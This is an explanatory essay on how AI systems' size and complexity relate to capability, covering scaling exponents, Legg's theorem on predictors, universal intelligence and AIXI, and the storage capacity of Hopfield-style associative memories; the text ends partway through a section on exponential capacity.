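# How an AI system's complexity relates to its intelligence

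## What complexity, size and capability mean here

AI systems usually become more capable as their builders make them larger or more complex, but no general theory predicts by how much. A system that doubles in size might become twice as capable, or more or less than that. The increase depends on the kind of system and on what one counts as size and capability.

Forecasts of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, often rely on this relation. Growth in size is fairly easy to track because there are records of chips, budgets and model sizes. To predict a date from that growth, a forecaster also has to know how much each doubling in size increases capability. Suppose capability still had to grow by a factor of 1,000 on some measure, and size doubled every year. That would take about 20 years if capability grew as the square root of size, 10 if it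 grew in proportion to size, and under 7 if it grew as size to the power 1.5.

An architecture is the plan for connecting and training a system's parts. It does not include the number of parts. A parameter is an adjustable number inside a model, roughly the strength of a connection. Training sets those numbers, usually by running the model on examples and changing each parameter slightly to reduce the error. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

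### Three quantities that share a name

"Complexity" can refer to at least three different quantities, which one small language model can illustrate. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, a complete kit for building a chatbot. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, reports that it has about 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python, and produces a model with about 561 million parameters. Training takes four hours on a rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and costs about $100.

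Nanochat's 8,000 lines of code are its design size, the amount of information its designers have to specify. An animal's design size is that of its genome, and a hand-built expert system's is that of its list of rules. At 50 characters a line, nanochat's code comes to about 400 kilobytes. Its 561 million parameters are its system size, the number of parts in the finished system, including whatever it has learned. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.1 gigabytes, nearly 3,000 times as much as the code.

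Design size and system size can change independently. A programmer can make a model much bigger by raising one setting, the number of layers, without changing the code. They could also add many special cases to the code without changing the parameter count.

The figure of 8,000 lines slightly understates the design's complexity. It leaves out PyTorch, a large software library that the code uses and other people wrote, and the text the model learns from, about 24 gigabytes that Karpathy did not write either. What counts as part of the design is partly a matter of judgement, but it makes sense to exclude the text, because whatever the model learns from it ends up in the parameters, which are already counted in system size.

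The amount of computation used to train a model is distinct from the model's size. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate that training a model with N parameters on D tokens (word fragments) takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Two models of the same size can therefore differ tenfold in computation if one trains on ten times as much text.

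In the strict mathematical sense, a thing's complexity is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the thing and then halts. A million repetitions of "01" have a tiny description length, since one line of code prints them all. A million coin flips almost certainly have a description length of about a million bits, because no program does noticeably better than listing them. Changing the programming language changes the description length by at most a constant.

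Description length is very different from the everyday idea of complexity as having many moving parts. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a hypothetical program that simulates an entire universe from its physical laws and might need only 500 bits. A program that printed the Earth alone would need vastly more, because it would also have to specify where in the universe to look. Random noise has the greatest description length for its size. Adding a gigabyte of random bits to a computer's memory increases the description length of the whole by about a gigabyte but doesn't make the computer better at anything.

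AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, shows how description length can fail to measure what a system has learned. It learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The program is short, but its trained parameters take up megabytes and took thousands of hours to produce on Google's TPU chips. Since the short program can regenerate those parameters, their description length is hardly greater than the program's own, and by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues attribute this absurd result to an assumption of unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, having the algorithm is very different from having the trained player.

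The nanochat model can't be described as briefly, because regenerating its parameters would take the training text as well as the code. Its raw parameters take up 1.1 gigabytes, which sets an upper limit on its description length. That limit is probably loose, since Finzi and colleagues warn that storing parameters directly can greatly overstate the information in them, especially when a large model has trained on little data. Nobody can compute the exact description length of a real model. The measure is useful mostly in theorems, such as Shane Legg's on how complex a powerful predictor must be.

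### The scaling exponent

Many relations between size and capability follow a power law, at least over some range. This means that capability is proportional to size raised to some power *a*, called the scaling exponent. Doubling the size multiplies capability by about 1.41 when *a* is 0.5, by 2 when *a* is 1, and by about 2.83 when *a* is 1.5. The differences are larger after a tenfold increase in size, which multiplies capability by about 3.2, 10 and 32 respectively.

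A relation is sublinear if the exponent is below 1, linear if it equals 1 and superlinear if it is above 1. With an exponent of 0.5, capability can still in principle reach any level, but each doubling requires four times the size. Where a lower score is better, as with a language model's loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of text), the exponent describes how fast the error shrinks as size grows.

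Capability grows more slowly in a logarithmic relation than in any of these. Each doubling of size adds a fixed amount to capability instead of multiplying it, so the tenth doubling raises capability no more than the first did, even though it adds about as much size as the previous nine combined.

### How the measure sets the shape

If a score *y* grows as size to the power 0.5, its growth is sublinear. For the same systems, *y* to the fourth power grows as size squared, which is superlinear, but it ranks them in the same order.

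This matters because most of the usual measures of AI have no natural units. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that researchers often choose a metric because it puts models in the right order, without requiring the distance between two scores to mean anything. Their clearest example is games. Suppose each player holds some number of lottery tickets, one ticket is drawn at random, and its holder wins the game. The number of tickets is the player's Bradley–Terry strength, so a player of strength 10 beats a player of strength 1 in 10 games out of 11, on average. The Elo rating is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, with 400 points for every factor of ten.

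Imagine a chess engine that gains 400 Elo points with each tenfold increase in computation, and that starts level with some fixed opponent. Ignoring draws, its record would look like this:

| Computation | Elo lead | Strength relative to opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10× | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 100× | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000× | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The engine's Elo rating grows logarithmically, its strength grows linearly (with an exponent of exactly 1), and its share of games won has almost stopped growing. If it had gained 800 Elo points a step, the exponent for strength would have been 2, but the Elo graph would still have been a logarithm. Which measure matters depends on why someone wants the engine. A budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, so a buyer who only wants to beat human players has no use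 for the extra strength.

Much of the dispute over whether intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute (computation) comes from the same ambiguity. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it. Benchmark results seem to support this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rise by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This is logarithmic growth, but it cannot continue for long because the score stops at 100%. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes similar curves for models that make many attempts at a problem. The curves look straight between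 about 20% and 80%, but form an S over a wider range.

The spacing of a test's questions can by itself make scores rise with the logarithm of model size. Suppose capability were exactly proportional to size, so that a model of size 250 could add up at most 250 numbers, a model of size 500 at most 500, and so on. On a ten-question test with lists of 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000 numbers, models of size 250, 500 and 1,000 would score 2, 5 and 10. On a second test, with lists of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 numbers, the same models would score 7, 8 and 9. Each doubling of size adds one point on this test, so scores grow logarithmically with size even though capability grows linearly. On a third test, with ten lists of between 910 and 1,000 numbers, the models would score 0, 0 and 10, which could be mistaken for a sudden leap in capability.

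Real benchmarks can show the same effect. Their designers want tests that current models neither all fail nor all pass, which favours a wide spread of difficulty, though designers rarely plan that spread carefully, according to Fogelson and colleagues. They also describe a related finding for models allowed many attempts at each question. If every question were equally hard, the share still unsolved would fall exponentially with the number of attempts. When difficulty varies, the decline slows much earlier because the hard questions remain unsolved.

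Pooling many benchmarks gives a better argument for the logarithm than any single benchmark does. The method assumes that success on each benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as some hidden general capability increases, then solves for the capability that fits best. Fogelson and colleagues cite an index built this way, and it correlates strongly with the log of compute. That makes the logarithm a convenient scale, but I doubt it makes it more than that, because the assumed S-curve fixes the scale in advance.

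In the simplest version of the model, the odds of answering correctly equal *e* raised to the power of the hidden capability, then divided by a number representing the question's difficulty. Capability could instead be defined as the whole exponential, and it would then grow as a power of compute. No test result could decide between the two definitions, because both lead to the same predicted answers.

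"Superlinear" therefore means nothing until something outside the test fixes the measure. Bits stored in a memory will do, and so will the length of task a system can complete or the money it earns, because twice as much of any of these is twice as much whatever the test. (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which averages over all computable tasks, is no help in practice, since nobody can compute it.)

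*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured an exponent of this anchored kind. The study tested five models from one family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on adding up lists of 2 to 500 numbers, with 100 lists at each length. For every model, the chance of a correct sum fell roughly exponentially as the lists grew, and the paper defined the model's capability as the length scale of that fall. This rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. The exponent was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.85, so doubling the parameters multiplied the length scale by about 1.61.

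List length is a reasonable unit, since adding a list one number at a time takes twice as many steps when the list is twice as long. The best estimates were also below 1 on the other three tasks: checking nested brackets, finding the parity of a binary string and looking up an item in a list. However, the five models differed in more than size. DeepSeek made them by training existing models from two families to imitate its larger R1, so some of the difference between them may have come from their starting points.

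Investors care about financial returns, and measuring progress that way could reverse the conclusion that returns to compute diminish. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord defines a language model's accuracy as 1 divided by its loss. On OpenAI's results from 2020, this accuracy grows as compute to the power 1/20, so doubling it takes about a million times the compute. Yet Ord allows that financial returns could rise quickly enough with accuracy to outpace the spending. Altman makes a stronger claim in *Three Observations*, that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If intelligence is the log of compute, even exponential value would make earnings a power of compute, with an exponent that might be above or below 1. Super-exponential value would eventually outgrow any such power. Altman gives no figures for his claim, and he runs a company that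 depends on investors believing something like it.

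## Legg's theorem: how complex a powerful predictor must be

Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program able to learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. This is the closest thing to an exact law linking complexity to power. Predicting bits is much narrower than what most people mean by intelligence, but the result also applies to agents that pursue rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring them.

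Legg started from a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of its length, and predicts the continuation with the most total weight. The method takes one sentence to state and quickly learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate. But no computer can carry it out, because no general procedure can tell which programs will go on to produce more output. Legg wanted to know whether a computable method could be nearly as simple and general.

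### Predictors and what they learn

A predictor here is a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s, stops after a finite time, and outputs a guess at the next symbol. It learns to predict an infinite sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that every guess is right from some point on, even if nobody knows when that point has been reached. There is no limit on how much time, memory or data the predictor can use.

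The theorem concerns sequences that some program can write out forever, symbol by symbol. A sequence's description length is the length of the shortest such program, and C<sub>n</sub> is the set of all sequences with a description length of at most n. The alternating sequence 0101… and the binary digits of pi both belong to C<sub>n</sub> even for quite small n, because short programs can compute them.

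A natural measure of a predictor's power is the largest n for which it learns every sequence in C<sub>n</sub>. Learning one complex sequence doesn't show that a predictor is powerful, because some very complex sequences are easy to learn. For example, if a sequence starts with a million coin flips and continues with 0s forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the millionth symbol.

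### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Legg proves his lower bound by constructing, for any predictor, an infinite sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every symbol. The first symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses when given the empty string. Each later symbol is the opposite of what it guesses when given all the symbols before it.

Suppose, for example, that a predictor first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last symbol it read. The sequence that defeats it begins with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0, and then it guesses 0, so the next is 1. The result is 101010…, a very simple pattern.

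A program that writes the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions to flip each prediction. The sequence's description length therefore exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant c, which is the same for all predictors.

If a predictor learns everything in C<sub>n</sub>, the sequence that defeats it must lie outside C<sub>n</sub> and so have a description length above n. That sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's description length must be more than n − c. This is Theorem 4.3, the central result of the paper.

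Letting predictors give probabilities doesn't help. A program can estimate those probabilities by simulating the predictor and always write the symbol the predictor gives the lower probability, so the predictor does no better than random guessing. Similarly, a program that runs a chatbot's model and always writes the token with the lowest probability is only a few lines longer than the model itself, and the model would predict the program's output very badly.

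### The matching upper bound

Legg also proved that barely more than n bits are enough. Some programs of length n or less write infinite sequences, while the others stop or get stuck. Let h be the number that write forever, and store h inside the predictor. After reading k symbols, the predictor takes these steps:

1. It runs all programs of length n or less side by side until h of them have each written k + 1 symbols.
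2. Of those h programs, it keeps the ones whose first k symbols match what it has read.
3. It outputs the next symbol from one of these, using a fixed ordering of programs to settle any disagreement. (If none match, it outputs a fixed symbol.)

At first, programs that will later stop can cause wrong predictions. But there are finitely many of them, and each writes finitely many symbols, so once k is large enough, only the h programs that write forever reach k + 1 symbols. Any two different sequences differ at some finite position, so eventually only the right continuation remains. Without h, the predictor could not tell when to stop waiting for slow programs.

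There are fewer than 2<sup>n+1</sup> programs of at most n bits, so storing h takes about n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log<sub>2</sub>(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. The rest is fixed code, whose length doesn't depend on n. Excluding that code, the total is about 1,021 bits for n = 1,000 and about 1,000,041 bits for n = 1,000,000.

Power, measured by n, therefore grows with description length with a scaling exponent of 1. Measuring power by the number of sequences in C<sub>n</sub> instead would make it grow exponentially with description length, because each extra bit in n roughly doubles that number.

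The extra bits also have little to do with better design. Going from n = 1,000 to n = 2,000 changes only the stored numbers, not the procedure. Nearly all of this predictor's complexity comes from storing how many short programs run forever, a count that no general method can compute.

### Computation in place of description length

Theorem 4.3 sets a minimum size for a powerful predictor, but a predictor can be large without being powerful. For example, a predictor could store a million coin flips, use them as its guesses for the first million symbols, and guess 0 from then on. Its description length would be about a million bits, but it would learn the same sequences as a predictor that always guesses 0.

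However, a short predictor can learn a wide range of sequences if it has enough time. Legg's Lemma 6.2 describes one predictor that learns every sequence some program can generate quickly enough, meaning that from some point on the program writes its nth symbol within 2<sup>n</sup> steps. After reading n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps each. It keeps the programs that reproduce what it has read, takes the first of them in a fixed ordering, and predicts the symbol that program writes next. Each wrong program eventually writes a wrong symbol or runs out of time, so the predictor settles on a correct one.

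This is consistent with Theorem 4.3 because the sequence that this predictor fails to predict is extremely slow to generate. Each new symbol requires a full run of the predictor, which takes around 4<sup>n+1</sup> steps after n symbols, far beyond the limit of 2<sup>n</sup>. A higher limit, such as 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup>, would give the same kind of result with a predictor that is still short but slower. A long predictor is necessary only for sequences that take an extraordinary amount of computation to generate.

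For any n, Legg constructs a sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although the sequence's own description length is only slightly above n. The construction runs all the shorter predictors in parallel. At each step, it picks the one that has made the fewest mistakes so far and writes the opposite of its guess. The chosen predictor therefore always makes another mistake, so every one of them eventually makes infinitely many.

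In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Bill Hibbard applies this to the physical world, using the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations in its history. Since 2<sup>n</sup> exceeds that for every n above 400, Hibbard accepts the predictor of Lemma 6.2 as an elegant universal predictor for any sequence our universe could generate. The predictor is useless in practice, because after only 200 symbols a single guess would take about 10<sup>121</sup> steps. It also couldn't try out a program as long as nanochat's 400 kilobytes of code until it had read over three million symbols.

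Computation can therefore substitute for a longer program, though very inefficiently in this case. AlphaZero, with its short program and long training, made this trade much more efficiently. Legg notes that the lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, because flipping one bit takes almost no time. A predictor that learns every sequence that can be generated with up to a given amount of computation per symbol must itself use at least about that much.

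Hibbard extended the idea to a game in which an evader writes symbols that a predictor tries to guess, and each side sees the other's past moves. Either side can eventually win every round if it has enough computation to simulate all the opponents it might face. Hibbard also ran experiments with players that recorded each other's behaviour in lookup tables. A player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player ended up with all the memory and kept it, although frequent random moves could stabilise the contest.

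Hibbard later proposed measuring the intelligence of such players. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) isolates the main idea, which is to rate a player by how fast running time grows among the opponents it can beat, and surveys several ways of measuring that growth. All of them tie a predictor's power to computation, with no direct role for description length.

### What nobody can prove about powerful predictors

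Theorem 7.1 concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of proof. For any consistent system that can express the relevant statements, there is some number m such that, for every n above m, many programs learn everything in C<sub>n</sub>, but the system can't prove that any specific program does.

To see why, suppose such a proof existed for some large n. A program could then list all the system's proofs in order until it found one showing that a particular predictor learns everything in C<sub>n</sub>, and print that predictor. The program would contain the axioms, some fixed code and the number n, which takes only about log<sub>2</sub> n bits to write down, so for large n it would be far shorter than n bits. The printed predictor would then also have a description far shorter than n bits, which contradicts Theorem 4.3.

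Legg puts m at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. That is 125 bytes, or two to three lines of code at nanochat's average line length, so the barrier begins at very short programs.

Theorem 7.1 matters less for practical work than it might seem to. The system can't prove that a predictor learns *every* sequence up to n, including those too slow for anyone ever to compute. But Lemma 6.2 has an ordinary proof, and it covers every sequence that anyone could generate in practice. Legg also gives a simpler reason to expect work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental: complex theories are hard to analyse. That argument seems stronger to me, and it doesn't depend on Theorem 7.1.

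### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Prediction leaves out action. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula. An environment takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, according to rules that a program can compute. The total reward can't exceed 1. The agent's score is

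Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent, V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's description length. The sum runs over all such environments. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter compare a few simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards after which observations beats both. Remembering one step further back raises its score, since it can then learn to alternate between two actions, and planning two steps ahead raises it again. These additions make the learner both more complex and more intelligent. For more complex agents, it is usually hard to establish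 which of two would score higher.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight as in the formula, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. A single equation defines it, so in a loose sense its design size is tiny. But no program can compute K, so none can compute AIXI or any agent's exact score. Legg's lower bound covers only systems that a computer can run, so it doesn't apply to AIXI. Programs can approximate AIXI, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains in intelligence, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026).

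Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. This is reasonable for a definition, but it means the formula has no term for size or computation. It can be used to rank two agents, but not to predict how a larger version of either would score.

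*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that size and score are only loosely connected. If distant rewards count for less in the score, a lookup table that stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, given a large enough k. The table needs an entry for every history the agent might meet, so it grows exponentially with k, and there is no general way to compute its entries.

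Another difficulty is that, because of the weights, two agents could differ greatly at complicated work and have nearly identical scores. Almost all environments have a description length above 100 bits, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes, but those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. Mastering one more environment of 1,000 bits would add at most 2<sup>−1000</sup> to the score.

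### The choice of reference machine

Description length depends on the programming language, or strictly on the reference machine that runs the programs, but only up to a constant. In pure prediction, the predictor receives the correct answer whatever it guessed, so a poor choice of machine adds only a bounded number of mistakes to Solomonoff's method.

Leike and Hutter use the fact that an agent might never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. They construct a reference machine that assigns high probability to an environment where any agent that departs from a chosen policy never receives reward again. An AIXI using this machine will follow the policy as long as it expects a little reward from it, because trying anything else seems too dangerous, so it never learns that the danger isn't real. This AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when its score is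 calculated with the original machine. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) explains the problem by comparing an agent to software that affects the world only through an interpreter. A claim that the software is optimal means little unless it specifies the interpreter.

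There is still no accepted definition of a natural machine that would rule out such perverse choices, although Leike and Hutter themselves call their examples unnatural. One attempt at a definition looked for a stable ranking based on how easily machines simulate each other, but no such ranking exists. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the machine is constrained.

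Even with a good choice of machine, an average over all computable environments might be the wrong goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth would do better here than AIXI. A passenger should prefer Google's self-driving software to AIXI, even though Google's software would do worse at anything unrelated to driving. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tries to turn the measure into a usable test, also concedes that the original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

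### How hard it is to find an intelligent program

Even if a fairly short intelligent program exists, finding it could take far too long. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post by the user Squark, conjectures that the time needed to find the most intelligent program of a given length grows exponentially with that length, whatever search method is used. This is clearly true of blind trial and error, since each extra bit doubles the number of candidates.

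Squark argues mostly by analogy. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, often seems to rule out a "magic wand" that solves every problem of some broad kind, and a general AI would be close to one. A version of Solomonoff's method that limits each program to T steps is computable but takes on the order of T × 2<sup>T</sup> steps.

Squark thinks evolution produced human intelligence by luck. In an infinite universe, even an extremely improbable step happens somewhere, and only the places where it happened contain anyone to notice. On this view, developers would have to copy the hard part of intelligence from the human brain because they couldn't expect to find it themselves.

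Commenters raised several objections:

- **Practical sizes.** An exponential problem can still be easy at the sizes that matter. Squark agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even if the conjecture were true.
- **Good-enough solutions.** Nobody needs the best program of its length. Finding the shortest route through hundreds of cities is very hard in general, but rules of thumb find acceptable routes. Another commenter replied that for some problems even a close approximation is hard, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP.
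- **Hidden search time.** Squark was using Levin's version of complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. One commenter noted that a search lasting 2<sup>100</sup> years would add only about 160 bits, so this measure barely registers the difficulty of a search.
- **Ciphers.** A secure cipher with a short key produces output with a tiny description length, yet predicting that output would mean breaking the cipher. Measures based on description length therefore count some very hard problems as easy. Squark answered that problems no agent can solve don't affect how agents compare with each other.
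- **Development.** However lucky evolution was, a few tens of thousands of genes now build a thinking brain reliably in every generation. Researchers could try to understand that process without repeating evolution's search.

The objection about good-enough solutions seems the most damaging, because the conjecture concerns the best program and developers only need a useful one. Squark's forecast also looks wrong now. Squark saw no practical way to invent the brain's problem-solving tricks without copying them, and gave theorem proving as an example of creative work that AI failed at. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has since produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with computer-checked proofs. A defender could say that language models did copy from human brains, by learning from what people wrote, but that is much easier than the reverse engineering Squark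 had in mind.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, made the stronger claim that creating human-level cognition is provably intractable. In their formal problem, a learner receives examples of human behaviour in various situations and has to find a program of limited length that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance.

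Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a flaw in the proof. The proof allows the examples to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that look nothing like human behaviour. The same reasoning implies that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable, but neural networks were already doing this in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to prove that human behaviour is learnable, which depends on how much structure the behaviour has and how well a learning program's built-in assumptions suit it.

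### Why these results don't predict a real system's capability

Legg's theorem has the same limitation when applied to a real system, since it also covers every possible case up to some complexity. Nanochat's trained parameters take up about 9 billion bits. By Theorem 4.3, the model's power can't be much more than 9 billion, but in fact it is tiny. Like most language models, nanochat can process only a limited stretch of recent text. Consider a sequence that has a 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0s everywhere else. The gaps eventually become longer than any fixed stretch. From then on, the model's input is all 0s both before another 0 and before the next 1, so it will keep making mistakes forever.

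A few lines of code generate that sequence, so by this measure any model with a fixed window has almost no power, however many parameters it has. We can infer very little from this about whether it can write a good email. The theorem doesn't take architecture into account. Language, images and games have a lot of structure, and an architecture that suits that structure can learn them without being able to learn every simple sequence.

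The definition of learning is also too loose. A predictor counts as having learned a sequence whether it makes ten mistakes or a trillion before all its later predictions are correct. Users of a real system care how much data and time it needs, and the theorem puts no limit on either.

Legg considered ways to make the problem more realistic. Limiting the time for generating each symbol makes the problem trivial if the predictor has no such limit, because the short predictor of Lemma 6.2 can then learn to predict every such sequence. Limiting the generator's memory has the same effect, since that also limits its computing time. A useful theory would probably have to restrict both the generator and the predictor, and account for how quickly the predictor learns. Legg expected this to be much harder. Twenty years later, Genewein and colleagues still describe the gap between the ideal theory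 and deep learning as open.

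## Associative memories: how storage grows with the number of neurons

Legg's theorem takes no account of architecture, but in associative memories, architecture alone determines whether capacity grows in proportion to the number of neurons or much faster. An associative memory is a network that stores patterns and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged or partial copy. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a reference to a physics paper. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve both authors, the journal, the volume and the page, and an ideal memory would retrieve them even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

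System size here is the number of neurons, N. Capability is the number of random patterns that the network can reliably recover.

### How Hopfield's network recalls a pattern

Each neuron has two possible states, +1 and −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, which changes some constants but not the method.) A pattern gives a state for each of the N neurons, so it contains N bits. Every pair of neurons shares a connection, whose strength starts at 0. Storing a pattern means adding 1 to the strength of each connection whose two neurons have the same state in the pattern, and subtracting 1 from all the others. Later patterns change the same connections, so no part of any one pattern can be read from a single connection.

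Recall works as follows:

1. Set the neurons to the damaged pattern.
2. Pick a neuron at random. Multiply the state of every other neuron by the strength of its connection to the chosen one, and add up the results.
3. Set the chosen neuron to +1 if the total is positive and to −1 if it is negative.
4. Repeat until no neuron changes.

Suppose a network of five neurons has stored only the pattern + + − − +, and recall starts from − + − − +. Each of the other four neurons contributes +1 to the first neuron's input, for a total of +4, so the first neuron flips to +. The rest already match the pattern and stay as they are.

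Hopfield showed that this process always stops. The argument uses a quantity called the energy, which is the negative of a sum over all pairs of neurons. Each pair contributes the product of its two states and the strength of the connection between them. Every flip lowers the energy, and the network has finitely many states, so the flips must end. In the example, the energy falls from −2 to −10. The argument holds only if the neurons update one at a time. If they all update at once, the network can alternate between two states forever, as Dehghani (2026) points out in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*.

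The network may stop in a state that is not a stored pattern. Hopfield stored five patterns in networks of 30 neurons and started them from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and about 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

### The limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron

Stored patterns interfere with each other. When a network is in one of its K stored patterns, that pattern pushes each neuron towards the correct state with a strength of about N. Each of the other patterns pushes the neuron in a random direction with a strength of about √N. These random pushes partly cancel, so their total strength is about √(K × N). The push towards the correct state is therefore stronger than the interference by a factor of about √(N/K), which shrinks as K grows.

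In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, five random patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half survived with fewer than five wrong neurons, while the rest turned into something quite different. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N patterns. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later derived the more exact value of 0.138N. Unlike the simple estimate above, their calculation includes the interference that wrong neurons add to all the others.

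The often-quoted Hopfield network capacity of 0.138 patterns per neuron holds only for very large networks that store random patterns with Hopfield's own rule, and it allows a few wrong neurons in each recalled pattern. With the best possible rule, pairwise connections in a network of N neurons can store up to 2N random patterns, according to *An attractor neural network architecture with an ultra high information capacity* (2015). The scaling exponent is 1 in both cases.

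### A steeper energy function

Hopfield's energy can also be written in terms of the overlaps between the network's state and the stored patterns. The overlap with a pattern is the number of neurons that match it minus the number that don't. The energy is minus the sum of the squared overlaps, apart from a constant and a change of scale. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) replaced the square with a higher power n, called the degree.

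With 1,000 neurons, a stored pattern has an overlap of 1,000 with itself and typically about 32 with any other pattern. At degree 2, each pattern pushes on a neuron roughly in proportion to its overlap, so the correct pattern pushes about 32 times as hard as any other. At degree 3, the push is roughly proportional to the square of the overlap, so the correct pattern pushes about 1,000 times as hard. The pushes from wrong patterns are random and partly cancel, so it takes about 32² (roughly 1,000) wrong patterns to match the correct one at degree 2, and about 1,000² (a million) at degree 3. Capacity grows as N<sup>n−1</sup>, where N is the number of neurons and n is the degree.

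Krotov and Hopfield stored four patterns in a network of three neurons. In each pattern, the third neuron is +1 exactly when the first two differ. At degree 2, all eight states have the same energy, so energy doesn't distinguish the stored patterns from the others. At degree 3, the four stored patterns have an energy of −24 and the other four states have +24, so the network always sets the third neuron correctly when given the first two, even though it stores more patterns than it has neurons.

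For recall without errors, Krotov and Hopfield give the capacity as

K ≈ N<sup>n−1</sup> / (2 × (2n−3)!! × ln N)

where (2n−3)!! is the product of the odd numbers from 1 to 2n−3. That product is 1 at degree 2 and 3 at degree 3. For N = 1,000, ln N is about 6.91, so the capacity is 1,000 / 13.8, or about 72 patterns, at degree 2. At degree 3 it is 1,000,000 / 41.4, or about 24,100. Doubling the number of neurons to 2,000 raises these to about 132 and 87,700. The increases are slightly less than twofold and fourfold because of the logarithm.

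"Without errors" slightly overstates the accuracy at these limits. The same approximation gives each neuron about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unstable there, so about one pattern in ten would have an unstable neuron among its 1,000. At degree 2, requiring every stored pattern to be perfectly stable at once halves the capacity, to about 36 patterns.

Krotov and Hopfield's derivation treats the interference as normally distributed. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) proves the same formula for a closely related network. The superlinear growth comes entirely from the choice of energy function.

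### Exponential capacity and attention

Demircigil and colleagues also replaced the power with an exponential function, so that each pattern contributes *e* raised to its overlap. They proved that a large network of this kind can store nearly 2<sup>N/2</sup> random patterns, or about 10<sup>150</sup> for 1,000 neurons. If the network also has to repair patterns in which 10% of the neurons start in the wrong state, their formula gives a lower limit of about 10<sup>80</sup> for the same number of neurons.

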